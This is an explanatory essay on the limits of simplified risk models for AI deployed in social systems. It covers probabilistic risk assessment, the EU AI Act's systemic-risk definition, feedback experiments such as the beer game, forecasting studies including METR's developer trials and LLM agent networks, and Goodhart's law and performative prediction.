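# AI in large social systems: the limits of simplified risk models and the methods proposed to supplement them

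## How a risk analysis simplifies the world

Risk analysis means working out in advance what could go wrong with an activity, how likely that is and how much harm would follow. Engineers have used its formal methods for decades on spacecraft, nuclear plants and chemical plants. Companies and regulators now also apply them to artificial intelligence, including AI systems that work inside markets, public services and other large social systems. These AI systems set rents, rank news, trade shares or decide who gets a welfare payment.

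In settings like these, an AI system's error usually has effects beyond the system itself. People react to it, other software takes it as input, and organisations that bought the same product may make the same mistake at the same time. No analyst can include all of this in a calculation, so every risk analysis simplifies. Much of the debate about AI risk concerns what these analyses leave out, whether the omissions matter, and what other methods could make up for them.

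### Social systems and the pictures people have of them

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives that determine how it behaves in use. In a benefits agency, it includes the software, the caseworkers who read its recommendations, the claimants who learn what to write on the form, and the budget that determines how many caseworkers there are. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes a "sociotechnical gap" between the social outcome that designers intend and the one their technical methods achieve. For example, software can correctly classify every claim it receives while the poorest people go unpaid because they could not complete the online form.

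Large sociotechnical systems are usually complex in a technical sense. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) uses the definition that Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the first AI researchers, gave in 1962: a complex system has "a large number of parts that interact in a non-simple way". Simon added that working out how the whole will behave is "not a trivial matter", even for someone who knows what each part is like and how the parts affect one another. This claim is modest, because it leaves open that enough effort or computing power would sometimes make the inference possible. Behaviour of a whole that is hard to infer from its parts taken singly is called emergence.

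*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a white paper without peer review, distinguishes complicated systems from complex adaptive ones. A complicated machine may have thousands of components, but an expert with enough information can analyse them and predict what the machine will do. In a complex adaptive system, such as a financial market, the parts also change their behaviour in response to one another. A prediction about the market can itself change what happens there, because traders read it and trade on it.

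Two kinds of link between the parts matter most for risk. In a feedback loop, an output influences its own cause. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers act on the predictions, which moves the prices used to make the next ones. Tight coupling is a link so direct or fast that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. For example, a power cut can take down internet connections that the grid depends on, causing further power cuts. AI systems differ considerably in how much of this applies to them, and Kolt and colleagues expect less severe risks from those that run in closed settings with few connections to other systems.

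People use mental models, simplified pictures of how something works, to predict what an action will do. Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded the field of system dynamics, argued that these models are flawed. He presented the argument to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in October 1970 and published it as *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971; revised 1995). The paper starts from the observation that nobody's head contains a real city or a real company. Every law and business decision therefore already rests on a model, and people have "only a choice among alternative models". Mental models are vague and incomplete, and they shift during a single conversation. Two people in a debate can hold different ones without noticing.

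Forrester thought people go wrong less in their assumptions than in the conclusions they draw from them. He and his colleagues went into troubled companies, asked the staff what policies they followed and why, and built computer models from the answers. The staff mostly described their own surroundings accurately. But when the policies were simulated together, the company usually did not behave as the staff had expected, and in many cases the policies they had adopted to fix the trouble were enough to cause it. Forrester attributed this to evolution. Until very recently, nobody needed to understand systems with many feedback loops and nonlinear effects (effects out of proportion to their causes), so "the human mind is not adapted to interpreting how social systems behave".

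His best-known illustration came from work with John F. Collins, a former mayor of Boston. They modelled how industry, housing and population affect one another as a city ages, then tested four common remedies for poor inner-city districts: job schemes, training, federal subsidies and low-cost housing. In the model, all four ranged from useless to harmful. Low-cost housing draws in people who need work and takes up land that employers might have built on. Living standards fall until the district is no longer worth moving to. The worse poverty then leads to calls for more low-cost housing.

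This is weak evidence about cities. The trap appeared in Forrester's own model, which he built from statements about structure rather than deriving it statistically from historical data. The result also depends on the assumption that people move freely until every district is about equally attractive, and someone who doubts that has little reason to accept the conclusion about housing. The example does show how a sensible measure can defeat itself through a feedback loop that nobody traced. Forrester based his claim about the mind on his experience in companies and with models, and testing it properly took controlled experiments on human judgement.

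### From a boundary to a threshold

A simplified risk model can be an analyst's mental model or a written one, such as a list of scenarios, a table of likelihoods and severities, or a fault tree (a diagram that works back from a harm to the combinations of failures that could produce it). The written models share a common logic, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) traces to a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick, who broke risk down into a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The EU's AI Act defines risk in much the same way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*).

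To illustrate the procedure, suppose a benefits agency wants an AI system to approve payments. Three checks back up the system: a program that compares the claim with official records, a second AI model that reviews the decision, and a caseworker.

The analyst begins by setting a boundary, here the AI system, the three checks and one year of operation. Claimants, courts and other agencies stay outside. Then she lists scenarios. One of them is that the system approves a claim it should have refused and the mistake gets past every check. Next she assigns probabilities. Trials with deliberately planted errors suggest that each check misses one error in 100, so she multiplies:

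1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

One error in a million slips through. Suppose that the AI system makes 100,000 wrong approvals a year and that each one that slips through costs the agency €2,000 (the severity). The expected number that slip through is then 0.1 a year, or one every ten years, and the expected loss is €200 a year. Finally, the analyst compares this loss with a threshold. If the agency tolerates losses of €50,000 a year from such errors, the system passes by a wide margin, and she turns to the next scenario. To get a total for the whole system, she would multiply probability by severity for each scenario and add up the results.

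Often nobody has figures this firm, so analysts sort likelihood and severity into bands and plot each scenario on a grid called a risk matrix. The British government does this in its National Risk Register for threats from pandemics to cyberattacks. Touzet and colleagues complain that published work on AI tends to do only part of this analysis. Developers measure what their models can do and treat the score as a measure of risk, though a capability is at most a source of risk. To estimate harm, the analyst also needs a scenario that specifies who uses the capability, against what target, and what stands in the way.

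### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

The most developed attempt to supply all of this for AI is *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from a research group, the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. The paper adapts a method that came to prominence in the Apollo programme and that nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of reactor core damage. It turns the method into a spreadsheet workbook with steps for an assessor, or preferably a team, to follow.

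The assessors first record which version of the system they are judging, where it will run, what safeguards it has and what period the estimate covers. They also choose a level of detail, from a quick review of broad groups of features to a long study of individual ones. Then they work through a list of "aspects" of the system in four categories: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the access and surroundings that let it act, and the areas of life in which it could cause harm. For each aspect, they hold everything else fixed and ask what would become possible if that aspect reached the highest level plausible for the system. They look for harm from error and harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody should want done. They trace chains of events forwards from the system to a harm, and backwards from a harm to the features that could have led to it.

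Every scenario then gets one of six severity levels, which the workbook defines by deaths, economic damage, environmental damage and so on, and one of nine likelihood levels. The likelihood levels run from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds beyond one in a trillion. For a long chain the assessors estimate each link and multiply, much as in the benefits case, except that each probability after the first is conditional on what came before:

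P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Analysts use test results as evidence for individual steps in the chain. If testers got round a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, that figure supports the estimate for the step "circumvention of safety guidelines", adjusted for how closely the test resembled real use. A table converts each pair of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. When team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and revise their estimates, and the team then uses the highest one that remains. Decision-makers can then compare the results with any limit they have set.

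Two further procedures cover interactions and effects on society. In one, assessors go through a matrix of aspects pair by pair and ask whether two together enable something that neither does alone, such as detailed knowledge of cybersecurity combined with privileged access to a network. The number of combinations grows too fast to check larger groups this way, since 20 aspects make 190 pairs but 1,140 triples. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using a catalogue of known and imagined threats for combinations of three or more, instead of a full search.

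The other procedure uses "propagation operators", which are terms for the ways a harm changes as it moves through society. The medical example starts with a diagnostic system that is slightly biased against one group of patients. Small harms pile up with use (accrual). Other hospitals adopt similar models, so the same patients lose out everywhere (correlation), and doctors adjust their practice until they depend on the systems (entrainment). The biased system has then become a public health problem. For each step, the assessors may use a simulation or an economic model if one exists, but they more commonly rely on structured expert judgement.

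This goes well beyond the benefits calculation, and it partly answers the criticism that risk analysts study machines and ignore society. But it has weaknesses in its treatment of social systems. Both procedures are optional and belong to the deeper versions of the assessment, so an organisation short of time can produce a report card without them. Wisakanto and colleagues single out the judgement of how a technical fault will spread through institutions as especially subjective. They accept that two teams may not reproduce each other's numbers and that estimates for unprecedented events are hard to validate. They defend the exercise by arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" does more for governance than an excellent answer to the wrong one. At publication the workbook was an early version in its first user tests, so its predictions had no track record.

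### Five assumptions

The benefits estimate of one in a million is calculated correctly, but how well it describes the agency depends on five assumptions that do not appear in the calculation.

A risk analysis first sets a fixed boundary, and everything else in it depends on where the analyst draws that boundary. If the housing department starts to treat an approved benefit claim as proof of low income, a wrong approval also triggers a rent subsidy, and a later correction may trigger an eviction. The risk estimate doesn't change, because housing was outside the boundary. Paz points out more generally that a model that poses little risk alone can pose a lot once someone builds it into a longer chain of decisions.

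The analyst also treats her scenario list as complete. A scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the total, as if its probability were zero. Wisakanto and colleagues offer an aspect catalogue to make such lists longer and less dependent on which hazards are in fashion. They do not claim that it catches risks nobody has thought of, and they warn that assessors may focus too much on the examples in the workbook.

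Then there is independence. The full formula for the three checks is

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, if A missed) × P(C misses, if A and B missed)

and the analyst may put 1/100 in all three places only if an error that fools one check is no more likely than any other error to fool the next. A common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together because they share a fault, a supplier or a model, breaks that condition and can raise the result by orders of magnitude. Here the check most open to suspicion is the second AI model, which may come from the same developer as the first. Kolt and colleagues point to the common practice of building many applications on one foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt), so that one defect turns up in all of them.

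The miss rate of 1/100 came from a trial, so using it for a year of operation assumes that people will keep behaving as they did in the trial. Caseworkers who almost never find an error may look less closely. Claimants, or advisers they pay, may learn which phrases get a claim through. Paz expects regulated companies to adapt too, by splitting up or renaming products to stay below a legal threshold, which would leave the harm much the same.

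The last assumption is that effects add up, so that a thousand errors do a thousand times the harm of one. This is nearly true for overpayments of €2,000, but not for wrongly stopped payments. One family without money for a month can borrow from relatives. If 20,000 families in one city lose their payments in the same week, the relatives are short as well, landlords go unpaid, and the appeals office has a backlog of months, which prolongs the harm for everyone waiting. The workbook of Wisakanto and colleagues avoids simple addition by reporting the highest risk level found for each group of aspects. This keeps a grave scenario from being hidden by an average, but fifty middling scenarios score the same as one, and a reader has to check the accompanying tally to see how many there are.

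Some of these assumptions are harder to repair than others. Touzet and colleagues review several mathematical tools for modelling dependence between failures, including Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link events by conditional probabilities. With these tools, an analyst who suspects a shared fault can at least include it in the model. Even so, Wisakanto and colleagues list failures that correlate across several AI systems as a problem that still needs methods. A missing scenario is harder to repair because the analysis contains nothing to correct. Changes in behaviour fall in between, because analysts can often identify who will adapt but much less often how.

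### What the simplification is good for

Simplified models are still worth using, because people without a written model rely on assumptions they haven't written down. An official who says that the checks "look solid" also assumes things about boundaries and independence, but nobody can inspect those assumptions. Auditors can challenge the figure of 1/100 by planting more errors and counting again, or by finding out whether two of the checks run on the same software.

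A crude estimate can also settle practical questions. In the benefits case, halving the miss rate of any one check halves the final figure, so the agency should improve the check that is cheapest to improve. That advice holds even if the true miss rates are several times higher, as long as the checks fail independently. Engineers at nuclear plants use the same kind of analysis to find where in a sequence of failures an extra safeguard does the most good. Aviation rules go further and require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, from nuclear power to finance, and found that all of them supplement probabilities with flat requirements against events they regard as unacceptable, which gives some protection when an estimate is wrong. They doubt that AI developers can yet offer such guarantees, because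 nobody designed the inner workings of current models part by part.

Paz argues that better risk models could not solve the problem, because risk-based regulation treats risk as a property of a product, when risk arises from how a whole system responds, including to the regulation. He would have regulators map interactions, reason about causes and run simulations. His argument is stronger against fixed lists of high-risk and low-risk products than against modelling in general, because a map of interactions is itself a model with a boundary, and somebody chose the rules that the simulated people follow. Paz bases his case on how complex systems behave in principle and offers no measured comparison of the two approaches.

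### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

How much foresight to demand is also a legal question. The AI Act places special duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's text defines this as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

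Kolt and colleagues object that this "largely ignores the unpredictable and cascading nature of risks" in interconnected systems. The objection is too strong about cascades, because they quote the definition only as far as "society as a whole". The rest of the sentence requires a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", so the legal concept does include the spread of harm. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page, which reproduces an introductory passage that explains the Act without adding rules to it, also mentions a "chain reaction" that could affect an entire city or community, and the capacity of models to interfere with critical infrastructure.

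The criticism still partly holds. A value chain runs from the developer of a model through the companies that build on it to their customers, but harm can spread outside that chain, as when the housing department trusts the benefits agency's approvals. The definition also ties systemic risk to the most capable models. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". A less capable model that made the same error in ten thousand offices could cause damage across a whole society and still fall outside the definition, though the Act has separate rules for high-risk uses.

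Kolt and colleagues' argument about unpredictability is stronger. When a risk is called systemic because of harm that has not yet happened, that harm has to be reasonably foreseeable. Lawmakers have good reason for this limit, since no company can prepare for everything. But an emergent effect is by definition hard to infer from the parts of a system, so a provider that examined only its own model could sincerely report that it foresaw nothing. Whether a harm is reasonably foreseeable then depends on how well a careful person, or a good model, can predict what a social system will do.

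## How well people and models predict social systems

A forecast about a social system can fail because the forecaster's model is poor or because chance within the system decides the outcome. Better data or more careful reasoning would have helped in the first case, but in the second even a perfect model could only have given the odds. The difference matters for any rule about foreseeable harm, because a regulator can reasonably ask a company to improve its model but not to predict chance events. A single failed forecast rarely shows which cause was responsible, so most of the useful evidence comes from experiments and very large datasets.

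### The beer game

John Sterman, a former student of Forrester's, used a board game to test Forrester's claim that people reason badly about feedback. MIT had used the game in teaching for nearly three decades. Sterman reported the results in a 1987 working paper, *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, and published a version in *Management Science* in 1989.

Four players ran a supply chain for beer as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they filled the orders that reached them, then decided only how much to order from the next player up the chain or, for the factory, how much to brew. The beer arrived several weeks later, or later still if the supplier had run out. Each week, a case in stock cost 50 cents and a case owed to a customer cost a dollar. Each player put a dollar into a pot, which went to the team with the lowest total cost. The rules forbade talking about strategy,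 and only the retailer saw what customers ordered, though everyone could see the other players' stocks on the board. The only outside disturbance was a rise in customer demand from four cases a week to eight after the fourth week.

Sterman collected 48 games over four years and discarded those with serious bookkeeping errors. That left eleven teams, or 44 players, drawn from MIT students and business executives. Their costs averaged ten times those of his benchmark, a simulated team that had no more information than the players and followed a simple ordering rule with the best settings he could find. He used this benchmark because the system was too complex for him to calculate the true optimum. The optimal costs could be no higher than the benchmark's, so the players fell short of the optimum by at least as much.

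Every game swung in much the same way. Stocks ran out, orders climbed, and then far too much beer arrived. Customer demand had risen by four cases a week, but the factory's orders rose from four to an average peak of 32. Sterman found that a short formula described most players well:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer already on order)

In the formula, orders cannot fall below zero, α is the share of a shortage that the player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. On average, the formula explained 71 per cent of the variance in a player's orders. The benchmark team took all the beer on order into account (β = 1). The players' average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 had a β above two thirds.

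Players who ignore deliveries already on their way order far too much. Suppose a player is 30 cases short, orders two thirds of any shortage each week, and waits three weeks for the first delivery. If she forgets what she has already ordered, she orders 20 extra cases three times and ends up with 60. If she counts it, she orders 20, then 7, then 2. Sterman compares the forgetful player to a restaurant customer who is still hungry and so orders another dinner whenever the waiter passes.

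The players also failed to see that the waves came from their own orders. When Sterman asked them after the game to sketch what the customers had ordered, most drew a wave, with demand rising sharply and then collapsing, and blamed their losses on it. Many thought that better forecasts of customer demand would have helped, but a player who ignores the beer already on its way can still over-order with a perfect forecast.

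This result partly supports Forrester's view that people's conclusions are weaker than their assumptions. The players knew the rules and the delays and still could not work out the result, but the game also hid customer demand from three of the four players. Sterman did not believe that real managers forget their own orders. He suspected that in markets such as commercial construction nobody sees how much is being built in total, because each firm knows only its own unfinished projects. If so, the error comes from how information is spread across an industry as well as from how individuals reason, and teaching individuals to reason better would not remove it.

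### Filling a bathtub

People can misjudge even systems without delays. *All models are wrong* (Sterman, 2002) describes tests that Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney gave to graduate students at MIT. In one, students saw the rates at which water ran into and out of a bathtub and had to sketch the amount in the tub over time. Only 36 per cent got it right, even under generous marking. Many drew a water level with the same shape as the inflow.

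Sterman wondered whether the students were misreading the graph, so he designed an easier test. Its graph had one line for the number of people entering a department store each minute and another for the number leaving, over half an hour. Of 172 people, 94 per cent correctly named the minute when most people entered, but only 42 per cent could say when the store was fullest and 30 per cent when it was emptiest. Finding when it was fullest requires no arithmetic, because the store fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest where the two lines cross.

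The same mistake is easy to make in a public service. Suppose an AI system that handles benefit claims causes 1,000 appeals a month, and the appeals office can decide 600. A software fix then cuts new appeals to 800 a month. A chart of new appeals shows an improvement, but the backlog still grows by 200 a month and families wait longer.

These errors come from poor models, and people can correct them. Anyone who writes down the inflow and the outflow and subtracts will get the backlog right, and Sterman argues that people can learn to think this way with practice and simulators. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against unaided intuition than against written analysis. But they suggest that an analyst should not expect officials or caseworkers to notice a slow accumulation on their own.

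### Forecasting what an AI tool will do

People might predict better when asked a direct question about work they know well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, researchers at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked 16 programmers how much AI tools would speed them up (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

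Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24 per cent. After doing the work, they still believed it had cut the time by 20 per cent. In fact, the tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. At that rate, a task that takes two hours without AI would take 143 minutes when they could use it, compared with their forecast of 91 minutes.

The forecast was understandable given earlier evidence. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found that 96 engineers at Google finished a set task about 21 per cent faster with AI, though with a wide margin of error. They warned that the figure might not carry over to other tools, settings or years. Anyone using it to predict the METR result would have made almost the same mistake as the programmers.

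The slowdown was measured in a small group of programmers who mostly used an AI code editor with models from early 2025, and METR now believes that programmers were probably working faster with AI by early 2026. The gap between the programmers' impressions and the measured effect matters more here. If people who have just finished a task can misjudge a tool's effect by nearly 40 percentage points, staff reports that an AI system saves time are weak evidence that it does.

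METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time for the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial and 4 per cent less for the 47 newcomers. For both groups, the range of uncertainty included no effect and a slowdown of 9 per cent.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. By then some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Programmers who used several AI agents at once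 had trouble saying how long each task had taken because they worked on other things while they waited.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis, tried to account for the missing tasks and people and estimated a speedup of 20 per cent. It deliberately uses values that favour a large effect, so the figure indicates how much the selection could matter and is not a best estimate. The programmers' expectations, which had only been wrong in the first trial, influenced which people and tasks METR could observe in the second. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have been missing the same kinds of people and tasks.

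### How much is chance

The programmers' error was one of belief, and a measurement exposed it. Chance is harder to pin down because an analyst can always say that one more piece of data would have made the outcome predictable. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, propose a way to state the problem exactly. They write S for the success of something, such as the number of times people share a post, and Q for its quality, meaning every stable feature that helps it succeed. Their measure of chance is

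F = E[Var(S|Q)] / Var(S) = 1 − R²

Var(S) is the variance in success over all posts, and E[Var(S|Q)] is the average variance that remains among posts of the same quality. An F close to 0 means that quality determines success, and an F close to 1 means that luck does. R² is the share of the variance that a forecast explains. It is 0 if the forecast does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if the forecast is always right.

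Suppose, for example, that weak posts reach either 0 or 4 people and strong posts either 2 or 10, with all four outcomes equally common. The variance is 4 among the weak posts and 16 among the strong ones, so the average within a group is 10. The variance over all posts is 14, so F is 10/14, or about 0.71. A forecaster who knows which posts are strong can do no better than predict 2 for the weak ones and 6 for the strong ones, which explains 29 per cent of the variance.

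The second half of the equation holds only for a forecaster who knows the quality exactly and knows how it translates into success. For any real model, 1 − R² includes the model's own errors as well as the effect of chance, so a low R² gives only an upper limit on how large that effect is.

Martin and colleagues applied the measure to Twitter, where data are unusually plentiful. They took 852 million posts with links from February 2015, trained their models on the first three weeks and predicted how often people would share posts from the last week. A post's content was almost useless for prediction, with an R² below 0.05 even when the models included how well the same link had done before. Basic facts about the user, such as follower count, raised R² to nearly 0.2. The user's past success raised it to 0.42, and to 0.48 for the posts with the fullest data. Nothing they added after that made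 an appreciable difference, so more than half of the variance remained unexplained.

That plateau suggests that chance limits prediction, but Martin and colleagues accept that it doesn't prove this, because somebody may yet find a better predictor. They therefore built a simulated network of seven million users, in which they could start the same post from the same person a thousand times and measure how far it spread each time. In this simulation, the forecaster knows everything except the outcomes of random events.

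When all posts were equally contagious, at a level that matched Twitter, the best possible R² was 0.93. When contagiousness varied by only 15 per cent between posts, it fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew each post's exact contagiousness. This is probably because variation produces a few highly contagious posts, whose reach differs wildly from one run to the next. Small errors in the forecaster's estimate of contagiousness had a similar effect. In a simulation with equally contagious posts, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error rose from 20 to 30 per cent.

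These ceilings come from a simulation in which Martin and colleagues set the amount of randomness themselves. Real sharing may be more or less random. R² is also very sensitive to rare, enormous cascades, so forecasts could score better on another measure. The finding that predictions are sensitive to small errors is more secure. An analyst would usually be pleased to estimate the contagiousness of a rumour or a software fault to within 30 per cent, but in this model an error of that size removes much of her ability to predict how far it will spread.

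### Running history more than once

The direct way to measure the role of chance is to start the same system several times and compare the results. This is rarely possible in social systems because, as Helbing and Balietti (2010) point out in *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design*, there is usually just one human history to study.

In a 2006 experiment known as Music Lab, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let visitors to a website listen to songs by little-known bands and download those they liked. The researchers divided visitors at random into separate "worlds", in which people saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. A comparison group saw no counts, so its downloads gave a measure of the songs' appeal. The worlds started out identical, but some songs became hits in one and flopped in another. The most appealing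 songs seldom did badly and the least appealing seldom did well, but the success of the rest depended a great deal on which ones happened to pick up early downloads.

Music Lab is better evidence of chance than the Twitter study because no missing predictor can explain why the same song fared differently in worlds that started out the same. But it concerns a market in which people copy one another, and some social outcomes depend much less on copying. The Fragile Families Challenge, which published its results in 2020, examined individual lives. Its organisers gave research teams detailed records of thousands of American families, collected from a child's birth to the age of nine, and asked them to predict outcomes at fifteen, such as school grades and eviction. The best entries predicted poorly and did only slightly better than a simple model with a few variables. Each child grows up only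 once, so the challenge could not separate chance from the effects of things that nobody had recorded. Whatever the cause, these predictions would be of little use to an agency that wants to know which family will be evicted.

### Networks of language-model agents

Unlike with people, a researcher can put the same question to the same AI agent hundreds of times. Baumann and Starnini (2026) used this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* to study whether tests of single agents can predict how a large group of them will behave.

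They placed 1,000 agents, all running on one small language model, in simulated social networks. A few agents began by sharing a political post. Each of the others learned how many of the accounts it followed supported the post and answered yes or no to sharing it. Whenever that number rose, an agent that had declined had to decide again. Separately, Baumann and Starnini measured how likely a single agent was to say yes for nearly every possible combination of contacts and sharers, with 200 queries for each. They call this probability f(m, k), where k is the number of accounts that the agent follows and m is how many of them have shared. An agent that ends up with m sharing contacts has had m chances to say yes, so the probability that it has shared is

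1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

If f were 10 per cent each time, for instance, three exposures would bring the probability to 27 per cent.

With these measurements as inputs, a standard theory of how things spread through networks gave good predictions of the average share of agents reached and of the number of initial sharers needed to set off a cascade through most of the network. One post spread slightly earlier than predicted, and another did too, but by less.

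The forecasts failed when Baumann and Starnini left out how many accounts an agent followed. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it too. If it saw 20 of 100 do so, the same fraction, it shared the post between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. In networks with a few very well-connected agents, a forecast based on the fraction alone was off by 17 to 38 percentage points on average. It usually overestimated the spread, but it missed a large cascade for a post about gun rights in a sparse network. No correction based only on the shape of the network could fix this, because the error also depended on the post.

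As Baumann and Starnini say, the predictions succeeded partly because of the study's design. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, so the measurements captured everything that could affect a decision. Even so, the measurements required about two million queries per post. Agents in real use remember earlier exchanges, follow different instructions and read one another's arguments, and each of these adds something to measure. The study also covers only one model, one prompt and four posts. It therefore shows that a crowd of agents can behave predictably, and that an accurate test of an agent outside its social setting can still give the wrong answer.

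### What a risk analyst can still forecast

A risk analysis usually needs to predict totals or averages rather than single outcomes. The benefits agency in the earlier example needs to know how many wrong payments will slip through in a year, not which ones. Averages can be predictable even when individual cases are not. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter model that explained only about a third of the variance between individual cascades. Its forecasts nevertheless matched average cascade sizes almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.98. Insurers rely on the same principle, as does anyone who estimates risk by multiplying a probability by a loss.

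The steadiness of averages is a good reply to the claim that social systems are too unpredictable for risk analysis, but it depends on having many cases that are largely separate, which is not always so. A thousand unrelated overpayments form a steady average, but a fault that stops payments to a whole city is one event, and averaging over imaginary repetitions of it does little to predict what the city will go through.

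Near a tipping point, the average outcome can be one that never happens. In Baumann and Starnini's simulations, single runs close to that point either spread widely or died out. If half of such runs reach 80 per cent of a network and half reach almost nobody, the average reach is about 40 per cent, but no run comes close to that figure. An analyst who compares only the average with a threshold will misjudge the danger, and would do better to report both outcomes and their probabilities. These probabilities are also harder to estimate near the tipping point, because small errors in the measured behaviour have their largest effect there.

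A poor model can also make a forecast of an average wrong. The METR programmers were asked to estimate an average effect and got its sign wrong. An analyst can estimate a range only from past cases or from a model, and faults in either will carry over into the estimate. If people start to act on the forecast, past cases may no longer be a guide at all.

Forecasts also improve once a process has begun. Martin and colleagues call using this early information "peeking". For example, a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total takings. Peeking works because things that are popular early tend to stay popular, whatever their quality. For AI systems in public use, this is a reason to watch the first weeks closely rather than try to settle everything in advance. But someone has to decide on the release before any early figures exist, and designers cannot tell from those figures which feature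 to change. In a tightly coupled system, all the harm may have happened before anyone reads them.

People also need a sound model to interpret new information. Players in the beer game received new figures and adjusted their orders every week. When their shelves were empty, they ordered more beer, even though enough to fill them was already on its way.

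## Feedback from deployed systems into their own data and targets

Customer demand in the beer game followed a fixed schedule, whatever the players ordered. A deployed AI system often faces a harder problem, because the people whose behaviour it predicts see its output or feel its effects and change what they do. Engineers then use records of this new behaviour to judge the system and train its next version. Economists met the same problem in the 1970s, when governments tried to steer economies with statistical models.

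### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

When Robert Lucas wrote *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), economists compared policies by putting each into the same equations for how households spend, firms invest and prices move, with coefficients estimated from past data. Lucas objected that the coefficients summarise people's decisions, and that people base those decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. He concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". A comparison that holds the coefficients fixed is therefore invalid, however well the model fits the past. In symbols, economists treated behaviour as a fixed set of numbers b, when it is a function b(λ) of the policy rule λ.

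One of Lucas's examples concerns inflation. Sellers see the price in their own market but not the general price level. When prices rise by more than they expected, they mistake part of the rise for higher demand for their own product and produce more. A simple version, with an invented coefficient of 0.5, is

output above trend (per cent) = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

While people expect 2 per cent inflation, output is 1 per cent above trend in years when inflation reaches 4 per cent. An economist who plots the data finds a dependable trade-off between inflation and output. But if the government holds inflation at 4 per cent to raise output, people come to expect that rate and the extra output disappears.

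Lucas thought short-term forecasting could still work despite this. Forecasters kept refitting their equations and correcting for recent errors, much as engineers now retrain AI models, so they could keep up with slow changes in behaviour. But accurate short-term forecasts were no evidence that the same models could predict the effects of a new policy. Behaviour can also change immediately, as when an income tax surcharge announced as temporary changes the share of after-tax income that people spend. Lucas's argument gives a reason to expect the coefficients to shift, but someone still has to measure by how much.

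In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart made the related point, now called Goodhart's law, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Central banks had begun to target whichever measure of the money supply had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen.

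In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a blog about central banking, Goodhart calls the law a "throwaway line" based on limited observation. The oil shock of 1973–74 had disturbed every economic relationship. A measure chosen for its excellent record probably also owed some of that record to luck, so it would have done worse afterwards even if nobody had reacted. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (Reserve Bank of Australia, 1986) cites a comparison of several developed economies in which the targeted measure behaved differently from the others in every country. This supports Goodhart's law, though the banks' choice of measure could have affected this comparison too.

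Goodhart regards his law as somewhat broader than Lucas's critique because it also covers the authorities, who may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation to claim success. For example, a benefits agency that judges its AI system by the number of appeals may see appeals fall because staff have made them harder to lodge. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version of the law in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is stronger than Goodhart's because it omits his "tend to".

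### Performative prediction

Lucas and Goodhart both described relationships that break down when people act on them, but a prediction can also make itself come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use the term performativity for both effects. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, a forecast of the fastest route is self-negating if so many drivers follow it that the road jams. The survey maintains that the subject is more than Goodhart's law under a new name. Researchers in the field look for ways to train models that work well on the data the models themselves bring about.

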